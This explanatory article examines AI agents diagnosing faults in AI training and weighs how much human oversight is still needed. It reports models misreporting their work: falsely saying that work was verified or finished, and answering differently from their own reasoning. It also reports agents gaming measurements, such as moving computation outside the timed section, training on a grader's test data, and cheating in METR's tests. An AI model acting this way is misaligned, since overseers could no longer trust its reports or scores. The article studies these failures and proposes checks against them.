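Agents often don't test an explanation when they could. In another case from the Mythos Preview card, an engineer found a program that inserted the reply "Acknowledged" after certain user messages and asked whether Anthropic's interface to its models required this. Mythos Preview said no and suggested that the inserted reply helped the program reuse stored results. It then reversed itself and claimed that the interface rejects two user messages in a row, citing documentation from memory. When the engineer asked for a test, the model sent two such messages and the interface accepted them. That single request would have answered the engineer's question at the start, though it did not explain why someone had added the reply.

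In another example from the same card, Mythos Preview reported that a training run had processed all of its target tokens, because it had mistaken the target number for the number processed so far. The loss was too high for a finished run, so the first of the five checks would have exposed the mistake.

Timing can refute an explanation just as easily. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a software release that went wrong. The model's account of the incident included an alert that had fired about three and a half minutes before the change took effect. A helper agent had reported the time, but Mythos 5 passed on the claim and missed that the supposed effect came before its cause.

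Mythos 5 had earlier called the same release healthy because it was searching for only one type of error while 77,000 errors accumulated under other names. An agent that stops searching after finding one fault makes much the same mistake. Mythos Preview did something similar when it wrote a tutorial on GPU optimisation. It found four more errors when the user asked for a "triple-check", and the user still found others after asking for fact-checking twice.

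Mythos Preview has done better work than in these examples. Outside testers gave it an unpublished machine learning task that would have taken an experienced engineer several days to a week, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights. They saw it test hypotheses and debug failures successfully, but they said it missed the fifth insight because it tested hypotheses too little, drew overconfident conclusions and had too little time.

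### Checks that never happened

A missing test is harder to notice when the agent claims to have run it than when the agent admits that it is guessing. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 describes a case in which Sol changed an internal research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, although it knew that this was false. When someone challenged it, Sol found that the script assigned the known target value to the result rather than obtaining it from the integral.

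Rerunning that script would not have exposed the problem, because it would have printed the right answer every time. A better check is to change an input. If the result stays the same when it should change, the program is not computing it.

Claude models have made similar claims in research work. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a case in which an interpretability researcher (someone who studies the inner workings of models) asked Opus 4.8 which model had written a set of transcripts. A helper agent could not tell from the records and guessed Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 then told the researcher that the answer was Opus 4.7 and added, "I verified this myself", though it had checked only some side facts. A colleague gave the researcher the right answer, Haiku 4.5, which the data set's description had already stated.

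In another session, Opus 4.8 claimed to be watching for failed software builds when its monitoring agents had stopped or were reading the wrong source. After being corrected, it wrote itself a rule about this, then broke the rule several times. Mythos 5 reported a security problem based on a test session that it had opened but done nothing in.

These cases are not typical. Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5 and placed 41 (4.6 per cent) in a category for stating unverified guesses as fact, and another 16 in a category for reporting work as done or verified when it was not. Claude itself searched for the problems, so false claims that left no obvious trace may be missing from these counts. OpenAI likewise says that GPT-5.6 Sol has a low absolute rate of such behaviour. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found that the model misrepresented completed work about 30 per cent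 less often than GPT-5.5.

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to falsely claim that it has completed a task. But it still often states guesses as facts when it could easily check them, and fails to verify important claims.

The most useful protection is to ask for evidence beyond the agent's claim, such as the exact command, its output and the time it ran. The empty session exposed Mythos 5's false claim as soon as someone asked about the session. Reading only the model's reasoning is less reliable. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol tools that did not work, the model sometimes planned in its reasoning to disclose the failure, but then presented unverified work as finished in its answer. Anthropic also saw Claude Opus 5 give answers during training that differed from those it had reached in its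 reasoning, or state answers confidently when it was unsure.

### When the agent changes the measurement

An agent can remove a symptom by changing the way it is measured. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview had to speed up the training of a language model. It found a function that ran outside the timed part of the program and moved the main computation there, so the timed part only had to look up the result. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded such attempts from the final scores and had people check every attempt with the top score.

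The gap between recovered scores and full repairs in BuggyMLE showed that a program can score well and still have faults. Cheating is a worse problem because the score may no longer measure the program's performance at all.

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, mentioned earlier, shows how large the effect can be. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. With its standard agent program, it detected cheating by Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had evaluated. METR therefore estimated Sol's time horizon in three ways:

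| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust, and even the lowest depends on detecting the cheating. METR also says that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the text before publication, but METR reports that it did not change its own conclusions as a result.

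The same problem arises when an engineer judges an agent's fix by a score. She should compute the score with code and data that the agent can't read or change, and inspect the agent's changes. If many fixes involve cheating, discarding them can distort the results. When METR discarded Sol's cheating attempts, it had no data left for several informative long tasks. If an agent cheats mainly on bugs it can't solve, leaving out those attempts will make it look better than it is.

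### Finding where another agent went wrong

If agents cannot always be trusted to test their own diagnoses, another model could look for the mistake. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) studies whether models can do this. Its benchmark, RootSE, contains 102 failed runs by coding agents, averaging 52 steps each. A step includes the agent's reasoning, its action and the result. In each run, people marked the first mistake whose correction would have let the agent succeed, called the earliest decisive error.

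Their system, TrajAudit, first uses the failed test to guess which phase of the work went wrong. It then hides tool results that show neither a code change nor words such as "error", and lets a model open the hidden results when it needs them. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found the exact step in 52.0 per cent of runs, compared with 30.4 per cent for the best earlier methods. The results varied by model:

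| Model used in TrajAudit | Exact step | Within three steps | Correct explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.9% | 70.6% | 45.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.0% | 65.7% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.1% | 63.7% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 45.1% | 64.7% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.2% | 61.8% | 32.4% |

Gemini found the right step most often but explained the failure less well than Sonnet or GPT-5.2, so locating a fault and explaining it are partly separate skills. The explanation scores may be biased because Sonnet 4.5 also served as a judge, although its verdicts agreed with people's in 93.3 per cent of the cases checked.

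When TrajAudit gave a wrong answer, it named a step after the real error 81 per cent of the time, and the average delay was 14.5 steps. The models found errors in the first fifth of the run only 19 to 26 per cent of the time, compared with 54 to 57 per cent for errors near the middle. An early misunderstanding may have no visible effect until the agent writes code based on it, and TrajAudit tends to blame that later step. An engineer makes the same mistake if she blames the last batch before a loss spike when the problem began many steps earlier.

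RootSE does not test the diagnosis of training failures, and newer models may do better. The benchmark is also simpler than much real work. Wang and colleagues started with 500 runs and removed those with ambiguous tasks, unfair tests or more than one failing test, so it provides little evidence about failures with several causes.

However, its answers have unusually good support. For 30 randomly chosen runs, the researchers corrected the marked step, left everything before it unchanged, and let the agent continue, and all 30 runs succeeded. There was no control in which the agent continued from the same point without a correction, so some runs may have succeeded by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain all 30 successes unless these agents nearly always succeed on a second try. The experiment shows that correcting the marked step was enough to make the runs succeed. To show that it was also the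 earliest decisive error, the researchers would have to try correcting earlier steps.

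## Whether human diagnosis can be dropped

An AI developer can divide the work of diagnosis between people and agents in three ways:

- People diagnose and agents assist. In the goblin case, OpenAI's researchers suspected the training, and Codex compared the outputs.
- Agents diagnose and people check. At Amazon, agents trace the failures and a human reviewer confirms each problem.
- Agents diagnose and other agents check. In TestJack, one agent writes tests to refute a solution and another rejects the unfair ones.

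People who only check a diagnosis don't have to find the explanation themselves, but they do have to judge whether it is true. If agents also do the checking, the developer depends on one agent to recognize another's mistakes.

### How developers work now

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announces that the company has an automated research intern, by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. These agents still need a lot of steering. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

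OpenAI's staff say that agents excel at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. In 2026, attendance fell at the sessions several teams held to help researchers with their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also declined. These declines suggest that researchers now ask an agent first, but they don't show that the agent's explanations are correct, because a researcher whose job is running again has little reason to ask why it failed.

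Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes how Anthropic rates AI's involvement in its AI research and development, using a scale designed by the research institute Epoch AI. The scale runs from 0, where AI isn't involved, to 5, where it works without a human in the loop. At level 4 the AI "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, and did not reach level 5 in any area that Anthropic measured. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, so at least 64 per cent was at level 3, where AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for such ratings and that having AI evaluate AI-generated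 work is risky.

Neither company's figure is specific to diagnosis, where agents may well be further along than in choosing research goals.

In November, METR published an outside review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found people remained in control and mostly used AI as a research assistant, but also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on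 its own.

The answer may change soon. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy concerning AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which Anthropic bases this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models.

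### The case for leaving it to agents

Agents can be much faster than people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little else. Claude went through the running jobs and changed one setting at a time until it isolated an obscure debugging flag, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally take two to three days. The diagnosis is good by the standard in the first section, although Anthropic does not explain how the flag caused the crash.

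Agents could be faster still if they did not have to wait for people. In an Anthropic study that Business Today describes in *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents spent about 80 per cent of session time waiting for human input. Without the waiting, a session would take about a fifth as long, but the real gain would be smaller because some of that input is necessary.

Agents can also search more material than anyone could read. The average failed job in the L4 study produced 17 gigabytes of logs, which would take a person about 20 years to read at 250 words a minute. An agent searches the logs rather than reading them all, and it can run many searches in the time a person needs for one.

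Without an agent, a failure would often not be diagnosed at all. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, so probably nobody would have done it.

Agents' scores are rising. GPT-6 Astra scored 78 per cent on OpenAI's debugging evaluation, and Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks at Anthropic reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, another Claude model judges the Anthropic sessions, and it counts a session as successful if the agent clearly did the task without needing corrections. A wrong diagnosis that neither the engineer nor the judge noticed would therefore count as a success.

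Anthropic also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in an investigation, such as finding out why a training run keeps crashing. The company picked 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A Claude model that was given the rest of the session rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice in 64 per cent of cases. In another 127 moments, where the researcher's next move was strong, it rated the models' suggestions higher about 20 per cent of the time.

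Combining the two results, if a share p of all decisions are detours, the model's suggestion is better in 0.64p + 0.20(1 − p) of cases. This exceeds one half only when p is above 68 per cent, so replacing researchers at every step would make sense only if they went wrong at more than two thirds of their decisions. The calculation assumes that the 20 per cent applies to Mythos Preview and that the judge is fair. An agent that offers a second opinion when a researcher is stuck could be useful even if detours were much less common.

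A last argument for dropping human diagnosis is that checking a tested fix is easier than finding it. Suppose any one of 40 settings could be crashing a job, and each test takes ten minutes. Testing them in turn could take almost seven hours. Checking the answer takes only 20 minutes, with one run that includes the setting and one that doesn't. Another agent, or even a simple script, can do that reliably. But a person can also spend 20 minutes on a check, so the argument supports having agents do the search without removing people from the check. The argument is weaker when results are noisy, because checking takes more runs. The fault in the previous section required about seven runs of each version. Confirming a fix also doesn't rule out other faults.

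### Mistakes that the reviewer shares

An agent and a reviewer from the same company may have learned from much of the same data, so the reviewer may accept the agent's wrong explanation. In the JetBrains run, for example, a change of machines caused the drop. If an agent had attributed it to the data instead, a reviewer with the same tendency could easily have accepted that explanation.

The reviewer may still be useful. In TestJack, GPT-5.5 refuted many solutions by a related model, though nobody knows how many wrong ones it let through. A developer can reduce the overlap between the two models' errors by using another company's model as the reviewer, and by giving the reviewer the symptom and the raw logs before it sees the first agent's explanation. But some faults may be hard for every model, as silent bugs were in BuggyMLE.

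People share blind spots too. They commonly blamed rounding error for the gradient accumulation gap, and the general fix came about three years after the gap was first reported. A person who reads an agent's confident explanation before looking at the logs may also adopt the agent's mistake.

Anthropic estimates that if its automated Claude reviewer had read every change to the company's code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic's engineers had missed these bugs, so the automated reviewer can catch some that people miss, but it would still have missed about two thirds. The estimate also doesn't show how many of Claude's mistakes an engineer would catch, which one would need to know before dropping the human check.

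Human reviewers also have more to read. A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says human review has become a bottleneck. An engineer who spent a tenth of her day reviewing code in 2024 would now need eight tenths of it to read eight times as much with the same care. If she doesn't have that time, her approval will mean less than it used to.

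### Unseen faults and unstated intentions

Agents usually start from a symptom or a target score, but some faults don't affect any number that anyone is watching. People were the first to sense something odd with both the goblins and GPT-4o's flattery.

People are not especially reliable at catching training faults. BLOOM's developers found their fault only by chance, and OpenAI released the flattering model despite its testers' doubts. For faults that break a known rule, an automatic check is better than relying on a person to notice, because a system like TrainCheck can compare numbers in every run, including ones that nobody would normally look at.

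People are more useful where nobody has written down what counts as a failure. For example, a user can find a model oddly overfamiliar without having a test for it. Once she describes the problem, an agent can measure it and search for the cause.

Some diagnoses depend on what the developers wanted. If a model refuses to answer a chemistry question, whether that is a fault depends on whom the company wants to serve and what risks it accepts. An agent can't work this out from the code alone.

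If developers write down their intentions, an agent can check against them more consistently than a person would. This would settle many cases, but not those in which two intentions conflict, such as when users prefer flattery and the company wants honesty. Even a perfect diagnostician would have to ask someone which should take priority. Anthropic acknowledges that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about goals, and people at OpenAI still judge which results to pursue. Better judgement would help agents predict what their developers want, but the developers would still be responsible for the choice.

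### Losing the ability to check

If agents diagnose every failure, fewer people will learn to do it. Junior engineers have often learned to diagnose failures by fixing easy ones, and agents are now taking over that work. According to Business Today, the junior share of Anthropic's technical hiring has fallen from 27 to 9 per cent. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why".

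The evidence is two remarks and a hiring figure from one company, and nobody has shown that its engineers have become worse at finding faults. Programmers no longer read the machine code that compilers produce, and software has not become much worse as a result. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop in July 2025, describes a similar disagreement. Some observers expect automation to impair people's ability to understand and control AI, while others regard it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

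The comparison with compilers is limited because an agent may give two different explanations of the same failure, as Astra's uneven results on DISTDEBUG-BENCH suggest. A compiler normally gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can reproduce its mistakes and fix them permanently.

Developers can preserve people's diagnostic skill with a modest amount of work by having them diagnose a random sample of failures before they see the agent's answer. If a laboratory has 100 failures a month and a person takes three hours to diagnose each, doing one in 20 by hand takes 15 hours a month. Those cases would also show how long people need and how often they fail to find the cause, which OpenAI's debugging test doesn't show.

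### The arithmetic of a check

Suppose agents diagnose 100 failures and get 22 wrong. This treats Astra's 78 per cent as the share of correct diagnoses, which is a simplification because the grading may have been lenient and an agent can also admit that it doesn't know. Suppose also that an independent reviewer catches 70 per cent of the wrong diagnoses, that a reviewer with the same blind spots as the agent catches 30 per cent, and that each rejects 10 per cent of the right ones. None of these reviewer rates comes from a measurement.

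| Reviewer | Wrong diagnoses caught | Wrong diagnoses accepted | Right diagnoses rejected | Share of accepted diagnoses that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 22 | 0 | 22% |
| Shares the agent's blind spots | 6.6 | 15.4 | 7.8 | 18% |
| Independent | 15.4 | 6.6 | 7.8 | 9% |

The reviewer with shared blind spots rejects more right diagnoses than wrong ones, and the diagnoses it accepts are barely more reliable than the full set. The independent reviewer leaves about 7 wrong diagnoses instead of about 15.

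Adding more reviewers makes the difference larger. A reviewer with a 30 per cent catch rate could be catching 70 per cent of the errors it can detect, like the independent reviewer, but be unable to detect 57 per cent of the agent's errors, since 0.70 × (1 − 0.57) ≈ 0.30. About 12.6 of the 22 errors would then be undetectable to it and to any reviewer with the same limitations. A second such reviewer lowers the number of accepted errors from 15.4 to 13.4, and no number of them can bring it below 12.6. A second independent reviewer lowers it from 6.6 to 2.0, provided that its misses are also unrelated to those of the first. Ten agents that agree with one another may therefore be less useful than two reviewers that make different mistakes.

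This doesn't show that the independent reviewer has to be human. A person who skims the agent's summary may catch fewer errors than another company's model that reruns the experiment.

A developer can estimate the error rate among accepted diagnoses by having someone redo a random sample of them from scratch. A small sample gives too imprecise an estimate. If 4 of 50 are wrong, the estimate is 8 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 3 to 19 per cent, which includes the results for both reviewers in the table. With 17 wrong out of 200, the interval narrows to about 5 to 13 per cent. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing data, mostly from capability benchmarks, may not show whether oversight can keep pace with faster AI development, and proposes metrics to track it. The error rate among accepted diagnoses would be a useful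 metric for this purpose.

An independent check catches an error in 0.22 × 0.70 = 15.4 per cent of cases. If acting on a wrong diagnosis would set a large run back 24 hours, the check saves 3.7 hours on average, ignoring false alarms. A check that leaves the whole run idle is worth the delay only if it takes less time than this. If the mistake would set the run back a week, the check can take almost 26 hours. When an agent can simply rerun a small job, there is little reason to wait for a person.

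### Where people's time is best spent

Developers can let agents diagnose some failures alone and have humans review others. Anthropic classifies 26 per cent of interactive sessions with Claude Code as fixing code, and nobody could check all such work closely. Crashes that produce an error message and take little compute to rerun are good candidates for agents alone. If a job repeatedly crashes with a setting and runs without it, a human reviewer adds little. Human review is more useful for changes to the reward function, silent faults, and decisions to restart large runs.

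Reward changes can affect everything the model does, and a mistake may carry over to later models, as the goblins did. The agent that reviews a reward may also have learned from it, so a shared blind spot is most likely here. Reward changes are far rarer than code changes, so it is practical for a person to read each one and a random sample of scored outputs.

For silent faults, people should decide which rules must hold and have agents check them in every run, instead of trying to watch every run themselves. One such rule is that the reward may not depend on the chain of thought. People should also read some outputs from runs that look healthy, because those runs may have faults that the agents have no rule for.

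Restarting a large run is expensive, and the evidence for doing so is often thin. The loss may have spiked just after an unusual batch, but repeating the run several times to prove the connection would cost too much. Before a restart, a person should ask what else changed and whether a cheaper test could rule out the agent's explanation. They can often do this while the run continues, in which case the check uses no computing time.

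People also need time to study a new model before it helps to diagnose and train its successor. Anthropic now keeps any newly trained model that advances the frontier out of research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay of 30 November that he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Two weeks would be long enough to notice a problem as obvious as GPT-4o's flattery. Even 90 days would have been too short for the goblins, which took OpenAI about four months to deal with, despite the help of complaints from ChatGPT's users.
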